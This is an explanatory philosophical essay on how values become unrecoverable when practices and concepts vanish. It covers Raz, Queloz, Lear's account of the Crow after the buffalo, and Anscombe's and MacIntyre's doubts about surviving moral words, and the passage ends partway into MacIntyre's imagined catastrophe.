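# How values become unrecoverable when concepts, practices and communities disappear

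## What does it mean for a value to be lost, and what would count as recovering it?

Moral philosophers, along with some historians and anthropologists, study what happens to values when the way of life around them ends. Chivalry and the horror of insulting a king made sense to people who shared certain customs, expectations and words. Later generations inherit some of the words and documents. Whether they also inherit these values, or could recover them, depends on what "recovery" means, and people use the word for several different things.

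### Values, practices and concepts

Here, a value is a way in which something can be good or bad that gives people reason to do, protect, admire or avoid it. Kindness is a value, and so is the excellence of a well-sung opera. In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) sets aside instrumental value, which things have only because of what they bring about. Food, considered purely as a means of staying alive, has this kind of value. The worry about losing values concerns only some of the things people value for their own sake. Raz thinks that the pleasure of a sensation, the beauty of a sunset and the condition of being free need no custom to exist, though people may need a culture to appreciate the sunset. Opera, close friendship and good law do need one, so the excellence of a well-sung opera could not exist before opera did.

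Opera depends on a practice, a shared, rule-guided activity that gives certain acts their meaning. Saying "the soup, please", for example, counts as ordering when said to a waiter but not when said on an empty hillside. On Raz's account, the practice behind opera includes going to performances, training at music school, listening to recordings, and reading and arguing about them. Participants may have only a vague idea of the value they are sustaining, as long as they behave roughly as it requires and believe that doing so is worthwhile. Practices also make some wrongs possible. The customs that make close friendship possible also make it possible to betray a friend, so when a practice ends, some vices may disappear along with the virtues.

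A concept is a way of sorting things that a person can master. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) asks what people can do once they have a concept, rather than what concepts ultimately are. Somebody with the concept red can recognise red in different lights, tell it from other colours, and infer that what is red is not green. Concepts are distinct from both words and values. The word "chaste", the concept it expresses, and the value of chastity can each survive without the others.

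Thick concepts, such as courageous, both describe and evaluate. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, calling Jane courageous praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. Good, wrong and ought are thin concepts; calling Max good praises him but says almost nothing about him. The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. The description limits what a thick concept can apply to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, many bad acts are not selfish, because a selfish act has to involve putting oneself ahead of others.

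Queloz picks out three features of the thick concepts he discusses. Facts closely guide how they are applied, applying them typically gives people a reason to act, and they belong to particular cultures, where they compete with alternatives. His examples include blasphemy, chivalry and lese-majesty (the offence of insulting a sovereign), but also gaslighting and mansplaining, so cultures gain thick concepts as well as lose them. Their tie to particular cultures makes thick concepts easier to lose than "good" and "bad", which will probably survive almost any cultural change. "Chaste" has its role within a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble" has a point within a certain kind of honour culture.

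Philosophers dispute whether the praise or blame a thick word conveys is part of its meaning or merely accompanies the way people usually use it. The answer affects how hard a vanished concept is to learn. If the blame in "lewd" can be separated from the description, a stranger can learn the description first and then note that people disapproved. Queloz thinks the two cannot be separated. On his view, nobody can tell what a thick concept covers without adopting, at least in imagination, the point of view of the people who disapproved.

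### Using a concept without living by it

Imagination of that kind does not amount to agreement. When Oscar Wilde stood trial, he faced questions about a story that he might have called blasphemous, and Queloz imagines two ways he could have said so. If Wilde had said "This is blasphemous" with righteous indignation and concluded that somebody should censor the story, he would have been making engaged use of the concept, treating blasphemy as a reason against a thing. If he had said the same words with sarcastic indifference, he would have been making disengaged use of it, applying the concept correctly but seeing no reason there to refrain from anything. Queloz takes the terms from the philosopher Adrian Moore, who was building on Williams.

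The sarcastic Wilde is neither mistaken nor contradicting himself. He understands how believers use the concept of blasphemy but declines to join them. He also understands it far better than someone who can only say that believers have a notion called "blasphemy", which is to mention the concept without using it. Disengaged use requires seeing how the story looks to someone it appals and being able to predict which other stories would appal them, as historians of religion routinely do.

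Engaged use of a concept has a practical side and an emotional side, and one can persist without the other. Queloz describes a person who no longer treats chastity as a reason for doing or avoiding anything but still feels pangs of guilt about it, and so has not fully disengaged from the concept. Moving between living by a concept and merely understanding it can therefore be gradual, and can take years in either direction.

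### Three events that go by one name

When people say that a society has lost a value, they usually mean that its members have stopped endorsing it. Many people today object to the words "chaste" and "lewd" because they reject the sexual morality behind them, and atheists are likely to feel the same about "blasphemous" and "sinful". These people still understand what they are rejecting, and some of them may change their minds.

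A value is lost in a different way when people can no longer act on it. Charles Taylor (2007), in *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review for The New York Review of Books of Jonathan Lear's book about the Crow nation, illustrates this by contrasting two cases. In the first, a customer tries to order a buffalo hamburger and learns that the last buffalo is dead. He goes without, but he and the waiter both know what he was trying to do. In the second, the same man lives in a future that has no restaurants, where the word "ordering" no longer means anything. Taylor calls this a radical impossibility. It is worse than a ban in one respect, because people can still attempt a forbidden act and take the punishment, but once the surrounding practice has gone, they "can no longer even try".

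A value can also be lost when people can no longer make sense of it. Someone who grew up with no idea of a sovereign whose person stands for the whole realm may read that a man went to prison for defacing the king's portrait, yet see only a harsh sentence for vandalism and miss the offence against the realm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) describes this more generally as a loss of knowledge. A society that has the concept of brutality can know that certain acts are brutal, but it loses that knowledge if the concept disappears along with the social setting that supported it.

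Being unable to do something is different from being unable to understand it. In Taylor's future without restaurants, a historian could explain how people ordered from a menu but would have no way to do it.

Unrecoverable values belong to these two kinds of case. If people have merely stopped endorsing a value, only their own opinion keeps them from it, and whoever wants it back has to persuade them. The boundary is not sharp, however. Queloz, who traces engaged use of a concept to people's confidence in it, argues that a person who has lost that confidence cannot restore it by choosing to; she understands the reasons perfectly well but cannot make sense of them as reasons for her. A change of mind also often leads to deeper loss. If enough people stop caring about a value, the practice dies out, and their grandchildren, who never rejected anything, have nothing to take up. Williams, in a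 passage that Queloz quotes, wrote that modern societies had given up the concept of chastity, lost hold of it, simply drifted away from it, or some combination of these. He did not say which, and there may be no single answer for a process that took most of two centuries.

### Four grades of recovery

If a value can be lost in different ways, how much of it is left to recover should depend on how it was lost. The table sets out four cases, with chastity as the example.

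| Grade | What people have | Chastity |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Texts, objects or recordings that testify to the value | Sermons, laws and novels that praise the chaste and shame the unchaste |
| Understanding | The ability to apply the concept correctly and see its point for those who lived by it | A reader sees why a faithful wife with six children counts as chaste |
| Engaged use | The concept as one's own, supplying reasons for oneself | The reader turns down an affair because it would be unchaste |
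| Real option | An outlook that a community could adopt and live by as things now stand | A community can arrange courtship, marriage and upbringing around it |

The scale is original to this report, but its distinctions come from the philosophers named here. Raz holds that people can know a value from records alone. The table's "understanding" grade is what Moore and Queloz call disengaged use, and the next grade is what they call engaged use. "Real option" is Williams's term for an outlook that a group could adopt and live by in its present circumstances.

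The record of chastity is enormous and in no danger of being lost, but a reader can have all of it and still not understand the value. If she thinks "chaste" means "abstaining from sex", a text that praises a mother of six for her chastity will baffle her, because the older usage covered fidelity inside marriage as well as abstinence outside it. Once she sees why people put those two things together, she can judge cases that no text mentions, and judge them much as people at the time would have. Her understanding has to be tested on new cases because she could look up the old ones in a dictionary.

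She may get that far and still be unmoved. Engaged use begins when she treats "it would be unchaste" as a reason not to do something, even though she wants to do it and perhaps loses something by refraining. Many religious people today meet this condition, so chastity is recoverable at the grade of engaged use.

Whether chastity is a real option depends on the community. A congregation that already arranges courtship and upbringing around it has that option and doesn't need to recover it. In a large secular city, individuals can take up the value, and some do. The city as a whole could hardly adopt it by a council vote, because too much of how its inhabitants meet, marry, share flats and judge one another now assumes that most people do not live by it. For that city, chastity at present looks recoverable at the grade of engaged use but not at the grade of real option, though this could change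 with circumstances.

Other values are lost at other stages. A tablet in a script that nobody can read may praise a ruler for some virtue, so that a record of the value survives but nobody understands it. Queloz describes a concept that people today can understand but cannot put to engaged use. The ancient Greeks spoke of the *thumos*, something in a person that one could think with, feel with and even address. Queloz allows that a modern scholar can learn to tell true statements about the *thumos* from false ones, and may even grant that some of them amount to knowledge. But he does not count "I can address my *thumos*" among the things he knows about himself. He does not think of himself in terms of that concept, and further reading seems unlikely to change that.

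Don Quixote is stuck one grade higher, at engaged use. He has read the romances of chivalry, and he treats what they say about knights as a reason to get on his horse. But he has nobody to be a knight with. The innkeeper only humours him, and the giants he challenges are windmills. He may not even have engaged use in full, because Queloz also argues that talk of applying a concept correctly makes sense only if there is at least some shared practice of using it, to which the individual has to answer, and Quixote has only his books. Perhaps engaged use can outlive its community for a while on borrowed standards before it decays into private fancy. If so, engaged use and real option are closer together than they look in the table.

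The scale also fits people who come to a value after the break better than people who already live by it. Those who live by a value may write nothing down, and on Raz's account they need not understand it well. They have the upper grades without much of the lower ones. Latecomers usually have to start at the bottom of the scale, with the records.

"Unrecoverable" is too vague a word to use by itself, because a value can be beyond recovery as a real option even though people can still read about it.

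### Are records enough?

The central dispute is whether a value can be recovered once the practices behind it have ended. Some hold that it cannot, because the acts that expressed it are no longer possible and may no longer even be intelligible. Others hold that records and imagination are enough, so anyone willing to learn about a value that people once created can recover it.

Taylor's restaurant example fits the pessimistic view. Raz takes the optimistic view that values can survive the practices that gave rise to them, that people can forget and rediscover them, and that once values exist, nobody need ever lose them except by accident. His example is Greek tragedy, whose forms of excellence he thinks exist today although the practices around it disappeared long ago.

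Some of this disagreement disappears because Raz and Taylor have different grades in mind. Raz is talking about whether a value exists and whether people can know it, while Taylor is talking about what people can do. A reader today can see what makes a tragedy by Sophocles great, even though no playwright today can enter a tragedy in the Athenian competition he wrote for. The remaining disagreement is about the middle of the scale, which is understanding a value. If that takes some experience of the practice, records alone may yield much less than Raz expects, and a reader could misunderstand the value with nobody left to correct her. If it takes only patience and imagination, understanding is safe wherever the records survive, and the hard question is whether a community that understands a value could ever live by it again.

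## What did the Crow lose when their way of life ended?

The restaurant comparison comes from the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, who used it to explain a remark by Plenty Coups, an old Crow chief. The Crow, or Apsáalooke, are a Native American people whose reservation lies in southeast Montana. They used to hunt buffalo across the northern Plains and fight neighboring peoples, including the Sioux, Cheyenne, Arapaho and Blackfeet. Within Plenty Coups's lifetime, the herds vanished and the wars stopped.

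### Buffalo, war and coups

A coup was a feat of bravery against an enemy, and warriors counted theirs. According to the magazine The Point, a man could earn a coup by striking an enemy fighter with his bow or coup-stick, taking a living enemy's weapons, or stealing a horse tied up inside an enemy camp. None of these feats required killing. He could also plant his coup-stick in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that spot or die there.

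Lear begins his explanation of this custom with hunting. A people that follows the herds has no fixed frontier, but it still needs to keep rivals away from the animals it is hunting, and the boundary those rivals must respect keeps moving. Counting coups forced them to recognise it. In Lear's ordering of what the warrior wanted from his enemy, recognition of the boundary came second to last and the enemy's scalp came last.

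War involved Crow women and children as well as men. The anthropologist Robert Lowie visited the Crow about a century before Charles Taylor quoted him in The New York Review of Books. Lowie found that girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, that women danced wearing scalps and drew honour from what their husbands had done, and that nothing was more likely to set off a raid than a woman lamenting her dead son. In *When the buffalo went away*, the essayist Vishal retells a story from Plenty Coups's childhood in which his grandfather sent him to catch a yellow butterfly. When the boy caught one, his grandfather told him to rub its wings over his heart and ask it for its grace and swiftness. Soon all the boys were chasing butterflies, because they meant to count coups and wanted to be fast.

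The US government confined the Crow to a reservation in 1884. It outlawed tribal warfare, and a man who took a horse from the neighbouring tribe now had to deal with the local police.

### "After this nothing happened"

In the late 1920s Frank Linderman, a Montana writer, visited Plenty Coups, a chief then about eighty, at his home on the reservation to write down his life story. Two other Crow men, Coyote-runs and Braided-scalplock, helped him tell it, according to the bookseller Blackwell's. Toole notes in *Negotiating Evidence*, when discussing how far Lear can rely on the book, that Plenty Coups spoke through a translator. Linderman published the book in 1930 as *American*, and a later edition, *Plenty-coups, chief of the Crows* (Plenty Coups and Linderman, 2002), includes contributions by Crow writers.

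The book stops abruptly. In a closing note, Linderman explains that Plenty Coups refused to talk about his life after the buffalo had gone. Plenty Coups said he could tell much more about war and horse stealing, but that when the buffalo went, his people's hearts "fell to the ground" and stayed there. He added, "After this nothing happened."

Taken literally, this is false. Plenty Coups married, moved to the reservation and testified before Congress several times. But other Crow of his generation said similar things. American Heritage's *Reading, Writing, and History* quotes Two Leggings, a warrior who spent his last thirty years in a reservation cabin, as saying of those years, "Nothing happened after that. We just lived." The medicine woman Pretty Shield told Linderman that the Crow never used to strike their children, because talking to them had been enough. But when a granddaughter ran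 off to a dance with a young man Pretty Shield disapproved of, she fetched the girl home and beat her with a saddle strap. She was ashamed of it. "I am trying to live a life I do not understand," she said.

The exact wording of this testimony is a risky basis for a theory. The Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Hearing Native Voices*, a school lesson on Crow and Sioux speeches, warns teachers that translators sometimes summarised or altered what speakers had said. Two of the three witnesses reached print through Linderman, but Two Leggings told his story to a different collector, Mr Wildschut. His words nearly match the chief's, which makes it less likely that Linderman invented the chief's last line.

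Another difficulty, which gets less attention, is how to interpret what Plenty Coups went on to tell Linderman: "you know that part of my life as well as I do." He might have said this because the later years contained nothing he could make into a story, or because he was sad and tired and Linderman had been in Montana the whole time.

### Lear's argument

In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) asks what Plenty Coups's remark would mean if it were true. He knows that a dejected man could say such a thing about a bad stretch of life, but he sets that reading aside because it assumes from the start that the chief was reporting a mood. In the interview University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he called the book an exercise in imagination, limited by the known facts, and said he did not know what Plenty Coups had really meant. The argument therefore concerns a way in which a people's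 history could stop. Readers have tended to confuse this with the separate question of whether Crow history did stop.

First, whether a movement counts as a particular act depends on its circumstances. A man who drives a stick into the earth has planted a coup-stick only if an enemy might contest the line and people at home will honour him for holding it. Without intertribal war, he is only driving a stick into the earth. Lear thinks that on the reservation, the same physical movements that once made up a brave act would be "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia".

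So when the war ends, nothing anybody does can be that act. The two restaurant cases show how this differs from ordinary bad luck. The customer who cannot have buffalo has still ordered it, but in a world without restaurants "no act could any longer count as ordering". A Crow warrior who died beside his stick was like the disappointed customer because he had at least tried, whereas his grandson could not even attempt the act, and so could not fail at it.

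This kind of loss could happen anywhere, and usually it is no catastrophe. It was much worse for the Crow because, according to Lear, everything in their life was organised around hunting and war. Taylor shows why this matters by imagining that some disaster abolishes classical concerts or professional football. The violinist and the footballer lose what they care about most, but each can still be a spouse, a believer, a campaigner or a rich person, because success in those things never depended on music or football. A former Crow warrior also had a wife and children, but if being a father meant handing on a warrior's skills, it is unclear what he could still do as a father.

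Finally, the loss extended from acts to virtues and roles. Courage, the central Crow excellence, meant striking armed enemies and standing by one's stick. Someone who wanted to be brave in 1890 could not tell from that description what to do the next morning. It was equally unclear what a chief was for. Lear concludes that the Crow had lost the concepts they needed to tell their own story, and that this was "the real loss of a point of view". Things still occurred, but nothing happened in the sense that no event counted as a victory, a disgrace or a step towards becoming somebody.

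Lear's case also suggests that people can lose engaged use of a concept without rejecting it. Plenty Coups understood counting coups as well as anyone and never came to think it worthless, so he had not disengaged from the concept as the sarcastic Wilde had from blasphemy. But his world no longer contained anything the concept applied to, so it could not give him a reason to do one thing rather than another. The US government imposed this ending on the Crow, which matters a great deal for judging what happened, but the argument would be the same if they had chosen it.

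### Radical hope and a thinner courage

Lear's book takes its title from how Plenty Coups responded to this loss. As a boy he had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream, as young Crow did, and the tribe's elders took his dream as a warning that the buffalo and the life around them would disappear. The dream also offered the example of the Chickadee, a small bird in Crow lore that survives by listening to others and learning from them. If the Crow could do the same, they would survive too, though the dream did not specify what they would then be.

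Lear calls hope of this kind radical because the people who have it lack the concepts to say what they are hoping for. A prisoner who hopes to get out can describe the street he will walk down, but the Crow could hope only that there would again be some good way of being Crow, by standards nobody yet had. Taylor accepts that such hope is possible and thinks all religious hope has this form. He is less sure that people can sustain it without faith in something, whether God, history or their own resilience.

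Acting on the dream meant siding with the United States against rival tribes, and later replacing hunting with farming. Plenty Coups said the Crow chose the alliance because it was the only course "which might save our beautiful country for us", not out of affection for white people. His reasons for telling young Crow to get an education were just as practical, and he took delegations of tribal lawyers to Washington to argue over land. According to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *From Warrior to Statesman* (2025), his diplomacy helped the Crow keep more of their territory than other Native groups did.

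By the old standard, Plenty Coups's cooperation with the government looks more like giving up than courage. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader whose people defeated General Custer in 1876, considered such cooperation dishonourable. Lear responds with a thinner concept of courage, one that no longer depends on the battlefield or the coup stick. He draws on Aristotle, who placed courage between cowardice and rashness, and on his own view that people always pursue goods they only partly understand and may be wrong about. In his account, it takes courage to keep acting while aware of this. A coward cannot bear to face what is happening, while a rash man makes a gesture to relieve his feelings. Lear does not judge between the two leaders and says that both deserve respect. Taylor thinks Lear's own account favours Plenty Coups, because Plenty Coups was responding to the situation as it was.

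This thinner concept of courage is attractive, but it is hard to say whether it is still Crow. A Crow warrior of 1860 could have told a brave act from a foolish one at a glance. The thinner concept covers far more cases and gives much less guidance in any of them. It also owes a good deal to Aristotle, although the Crow were supposed to find new meanings in their own tradition. The Chickadee and the practice of seeking guidance in dreams are better candidates for Crow resources. But if those still worked after the buffalo had gone, then not everything in Crow life depended on hunting and war. Radical hope needs a few concepts to survive the collapse because it has to be built from them.

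Lear also counts the land the Crow kept as evidence that the hope was justified. It is some evidence that the chief judged well, but it has less to do with whether he was brave, since a leader who reasoned the same way and lost everything would have been just as brave.

### Impossible or unintelligible?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, admired the book but thought Lear wavered between two different disasters. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Dreyfus (2009) calls it cultural devastation when a way of life has become impossible, and cultural collapse when it has become unintelligible, even to the people who used to live it. He compares devastation to losing a person one loves. Someone in that position cannot go on with their old life but knows exactly why it was good, and the danger is nostalgia. Collapse is like falling out of love, when someone can no longer see what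 the attraction was and would only be embarrassed to get the person back.

Dreyfus points out that both of Lear's restaurant stories describe bereavement, since people in a world without restaurants could still sit at home and miss them. He says a case of unintelligibility would require a customer who had built her life around buffalo burgers and then became a crusading vegetarian, unable to conceive of anyone wanting one. He asks which case Plenty Coups resembles. In 1921, officials asked the chief to represent the Plains peoples at the dedication of the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier in Arlington, and he laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the tomb. Was he saying that a life of heroic fighting was over, or had he ceased to understand why people would fight over territory and scalp one another?

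The evidence favours the first answer. A few years after the ceremony at Arlington, Plenty Coups was telling Linderman about his raids and saying he had plenty more such stories. Converts do not usually talk that way about what they have renounced. The Buffalo Bill Center of the West describes his gesture at the ceremony as a tribute to the Crow and to everyone who had fallen in war, which would be a strange tribute if he now found war incomprehensible. Lear himself thought that anyone who went through the motions of counting coups on the reservation would be indulging in nostalgia, which is a symptom of devastation on Dreyfus's test. *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse* (Taggart, 2015) reports that the dangers Dreyfus expects after a true collapse are fanaticism and nihilism, so the difference matters in practice because a leader who has to guard against those has a different job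 from one whose people are grieving.

Replying in the same journal, Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, says that the threat was to practical intelligibility, and that people overlook it because they keep putting the problem in terms of theoretical reason. He had explained the idea in a talk the year before, according to notes in Heidegger Group's *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008). Three things can go wrong with marriage, he said. A woman's marriage to a particular man may stop making sense to her, or the whole idea of marriage may. Both are facts about her psychology. Or the concept itself may break down, as it would if the rulers of a future ideal city abolished intimacy and sexual reproduction. She could then still remember what marriage was and explain it to the young, but nothing she did could make her somebody's wife. Lear thought the Crow had suffered this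 last kind of breakdown.

The reply answers the charge of confusion, but Dreyfus can still fairly object to the word "unintelligible". In the terms used for chastity, Dreyfus's vegetarian has lost even understanding. Lear's Crow still have understanding but have lost engaged use and the real option, and most people would say they knew all too well what they were missing.

Even so, bereavement is too mild a comparison. When a husband dies, marriage continues as an institution. Other people understand what his widow has lost, there are customs for how to treat her, and she has a recognised role as a widow. That role would disappear if marriage were abolished. Two Leggings had no recognised role as a retired warrior, because there were no younger warriors.

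In a later essay, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Wisdom Won from Illness*, Lear described people who cannot see how to carry the concepts of their past into their future, and who ask what it now means to be a Crow. He heard something similar from doctors who, because of paperwork and the fear of lawsuits, no longer knew how to be doctors. The comparison suggests that this kind of breakdown comes in degrees, though the reviewer remarks that the Crow's situation seems different, and it surely is, since the doctors still had patients.

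Nancy Sherman, a philosopher at Georgetown University, commented on the book alongside Dreyfus and raised a problem that would remain even if their dispute were settled. In *The fate of a warrior culture*, Sherman (2009) asks what it means to speak of the "annihilation" of a culture, and how a nation goes on when the concepts it has lived by for centuries are gone. She also asks what it would mean to stop, once the signs of going on have disappeared. If the old practices were the only guide to which new acts carried them forward, then after those practices ended, neither the Crow nor anyone else would have a standard for telling a continuation from a fresh start.

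### The Sun Dance

The Crow Sun Dance is a test of this, because the Crow gave it up and two generations later had a Sun Dance again. *Pre-1875 Crow Sun Dance*, an entry in the archive of the Crow tribal college, Little Big Horn College, records that the Crow held the old ceremony only when someone who had lost a relative in battle asked for it, in order to take revenge on the enemy responsible. The ceremony called for a hundred buffalo tongues. A war party usually went out within a year to inflict the same loss on that enemy. Lowie likewise described the dance as a prayer for revenge.

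The Crow's own Sun Dance had been a way of getting even with their enemies. They abandoned it in about 1875, and in 1941 they took up a different Sun Dance from the Shoshone of the Wind River reservation in Wyoming. Clemmer (1985), in a review of the anthropologist Fred Voget's book *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, credits a Crow man, William Big Day, with championing the new dance and a Shoshone, John Truhujo, with introducing it. The Crow and the Shoshone had once been at war, and Little Big Horn College's *The Shoshone Dance and its Attendant Ceremonies* records that each had wiped out a village of the other.

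The dance's purpose also changed. Clemmer writes that individuals from a particular district sponsor the modern dance under the guidance of a particular religious leader. The Crow adopted it for much the same reason they had adopted peyote religion and fundamentalist Christianity. They were open to any ritual that promised success, especially if a dream had confirmed it. Voget's *The Shoshoni-Crow Sun Dance*, based on some forty years of fieldwork, adds that the dance helped the Crow reassert their identity as a people.

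Much of this fits Lear's thesis. Nobody in 1941 could ask for a dance that would send a war party against the Sioux, so avenging the dead through the dance could not be recovered as a real option, and the new ceremony did not bring it back. The Crow also did not try to rebuild their own dance from descriptions, although Lowie and others had recorded a good deal of it. They went to people who were still dancing, much as learners of a dying language may look for a living speaker. Perhaps the descriptions left out what a dancer most needs to know, or perhaps nobody wanted a revenge ceremony any more, in which case we can learn little about records from the choice.

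The dates are harder to reconcile with Lear's account. The dance lapsed about nine years before the government confined the Crow to the reservation, and Crow warriors were still fighting during those years. If a ceremony dies when the practice that gives it a point dies, the dance should have lasted until the fighting ended. Other rites lasted longer than this account predicts. Voget found that the Crow kept up many traditional observances after 1875, despite opposition from missionaries and the federal government. They probably would not have done so if nothing they did had meant anything to them.

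### Did Crow culture end at all?

Taylor puts the thesis most bluntly when he says that many of the Crow survive but their culture is gone. Voget's evidence, as Clemmer reads it, suggests instead that Crow culture changed profoundly under outside influence but kept evolving separately from that of white Americans. Clemmer does criticise Voget for neglecting the poverty and colonial conditions of reservation life.

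Crow writers have also presented Plenty Coups as more than the last representative of a lost way of life. Barney Old Coyote Jr. and Phenocia Bauerle introduce the 2002 edition of Linderman's book, and Charter Books' *Plenty-coups* page describes their introduction as an account of his enduring importance to the Crow in the twenty-first century. Timothy McCleary, who teaches at Little Big Horn College, contributed an afterword on Plenty Coups' role in the early reservation years, a period the chief himself would not discuss.

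According to the objection from continuity, Lear mistakes the despair of one generation, or of its warriors, for the end of a people's history. Boys who had trained for years to count coups could no longer do so, but children born on the reservation had never expected to, and they grew up with clans, ceremonies and quarrels of their own. The objection seems right about Crow culture as a whole, and it counts against Lear's claim that hunting and war organised everything. It does not affect his narrower claim about coups, since continuity in religion or family life would not make it possible to plant a coup-stick.

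The debate over whether the Crow way of life collapsed or survived does not simply set Lear against Native people. McCleary praised Lear for portraying the ethical problems that Plenty Coups had to overcome. Mervyn Tano of the International Institute for Indigenous Resource Management thought Lear's point still held. A tribe's water quality specialist, he wrote, may be excellent at the job, know the tribe's history and take part in its ceremonies, but not know how to make that job a way of being an outstanding member of the tribe. If Tano is right, Crow and other tribal communities can have much continuity with their past and still lack what the word "chief" once provided.

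Lear's view shifted as he got to know more Crow people. Soon after the book came out, the faculty of Little Big Horn College invited him to speak. Less than thirty seconds into his talk, an elder asked, "Who are your people?" He answered that he was Jewish, and that his ancestors were escaping from Europe around the time theirs were moving onto the reservation. The audience wanted practical advice on how the Jews had managed not to become an extinct tribe. They were not sure that the Crow would still be there in fifty years.

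The friendships lasted for most of two decades, and one result was *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors*, an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago. Its curator, Nina Sanders, was the first Crow to curate a show there, and Lear watched her fight for a year over its design and who would make which decisions. Seventy Crow came to Chicago for the celebration. At the closing ceremony, a tribal leader told Sanders, "You have counted coups today."

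Lear agreed that she had. He said he had seen the concept "being brought back to a new life" after a hundred years, and that this was what he had been trying to understand when he wrote the book. If so, his old claim that nothing can count as counting coups was true only for a time. But the leader may have been speaking figuratively. Young Crow also kept using the phrase in the early reservation years, and The Point describes this use as largely symbolic. A single remark at a celebration cannot show that the concept is living rather than a figure of speech. That depends on whether the Crow now use it to tell cases apart, so that one hard-won success earns the name and another does not, and people argue about the ones in between.

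Even on the generous reading, the concept that came back is a successor to the old one. It keeps the honour, the struggle and the recognition forced from outsiders, but drops the enemy warrior and the stolen horse. Lear thought Plenty Coups would have seen the connection at once if he had lived to watch the parade, but that as a young warrior he could not have conceived of organising an exhibition as a way of counting coups.

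## Can a moral concept disappear while its word survives?

Crow speakers still say "counted coups", but that alone does not show whether they still have the concept. Some philosophers raise the same doubt about common moral words such as "ought". They think a moral word can still sound serious and move people after they have lost the concept it once expressed.

### The phlogiston puzzle

The concept of phlogiston is a simpler case than a moral concept. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that everything combustible contains phlogiston, a substance that escapes during burning. The theory failed, and the word is now used almost only to say that phlogiston does not exist. In *Conceptual Corruption*, Teichmann (2022) asks whether people have therefore lost the concept.

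A moral concept apparently cannot disappear while its word survives, since anyone who understands "There is no phlogiston" must have the concept of phlogiston. The word's job was to explain fire, which it never could do, yet it was hardly meaningless when chemists used it. This counts against the reply that a word's meaning is the job it does and that "phlogiston" can no longer do its job, because by that reasoning the chemists had no concept either.

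A tidier solution is to read "phlogiston" as short for "the substance that things release when they burn". On this reading, the chemists' claims were false rather than senseless, and people today still have the concept of phlogiston, roughly as they have the concept of a unicorn. Teichmann is not convinced that this is a good policy in general, and asks whether anyone would want to analyse "water" in the same way.

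An atheist can think that "sinful", like "unicorn", applies to nothing. If a sin is an offence against God and there is no God, then nothing is sinful, and everyone who ever called anything sinful was mistaken. The atheist still has the concept, because she needs it to say what she is denying. The more radical claim is that people can use a moral word earnestly and often without saying anything with it, true or false.

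### Anscombe on "ought"

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) claimed that the moral "ought" had survived as a word after its concept disappeared. She accepted most uses of "ought". Machinery ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil, and a man ought not to cheat his grocer because cheating is unjust. But modern speakers also say "ought" with a special emphasis that seems to pass an absolute verdict on an action, as a jury does with "guilty". She wanted to know where this verdict came from.

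Anscombe's answer was historical. Aristotle could call a man a scoundrel and an act unjust, impious or disgraceful, but he had no general term meaning "illicit". Christianity took its ethics from the Torah and taught that God's law commands whatever virtue requires. A Greek verb for missing the mark came to mean sinning, and "ought" came to mean something like "is bound by law to". People later stopped thinking of God as a lawgiver, but "ought" kept its solemn emphasis. Anscombe dated this change in belief to as early as the Reformation, because Protestants taught that God had given the law to show people they were incapable of keeping it.

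Anscombe compared this to a society that had abolished and forgotten criminal law and criminal courts but kept the notion "criminal". A philosopher who came across such a society might notice that the word aroused a peculiar feeling and conclude that the feeling gave the word its sense. She thought David Hume had been in this position with "obligation" in the eighteenth century. She wrote that "ought" had become "a word of mere mesmeric force", and recommended that people drop its moral use, if they could, and ask instead whether an act was unjust or untruthful.

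If Anscombe was right, thin concepts are not always more likely to survive than thick ones. "Unjust", a thick concept, survives because it still describes recognisable acts, such as not paying the grocer. On her account, the thin moral "ought" depended on one theology and lost its sense when people abandoned that theology, even though it seems to belong to no particular culture.

Anscombe described the situation as the "survival of a concept outside the framework of thought" that had made it intelligible. This sounds contradictory, because a concept that needs a framework could not survive without it. Conant (1996), in *Reply*, argues that only the word survives. He fills in her example by imagining a future society where everyone behaves so well that there are no laws, courts or prisons. People there still call an umpire's decision or a piece of editing "criminal", and they make sense when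 they do. But they cannot mean what people now mean by the word, because that concept has its place among others such as guilt and punishment. They become confused only if they also want the word to condemn the umpire as a court would.

Anscombe elsewhere explained how such confusion can go unnoticed. A child who has eaten a cake may want that same cake back, which is physically impossible. But suppose the child has heard a bang and wants that very bang again, not another one. Nobody can say what would satisfy this wish. The words "have it again" seem to make sense here because they make sense for the cake, but nobody has given them a use for the bang.

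This kind of confusion can arise without a loss of religious belief. Conant finds an example in the work of Søren Kierkegaard, who thought that almost everyone in nineteenth-century Denmark believed they were Christians and almost no one was. His countrymen had been baptized and went to church on Sundays. Kierkegaard held that "Christian" has its meaning within a life that Christianity shapes throughout, and that his readers wanted the word to apply to them without wanting such a life. Anscombe blamed the end of a belief, whereas Kierkegaard's Danes had kept the belief, or thought they had, and given up the practice. His version is closer to the Crow case, since planting a coup-stick could become impossible for Crow warriors without any change in their beliefs.

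### MacIntyre's catastrophe and the Hawaiian taboos

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre extended the suspicion from "ought" to moral language as a whole. The book opens with an imaginary disaster, which Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition* traces to Walter M. Miller's science-fiction novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental catastrophes. Mobs burn laboratories and books, and a new government ends science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from half-chapters, single pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. They all think they are doing science, and they debate the merits of relativity and phlogiston while their children memorize the surviving parts of the periodic table.

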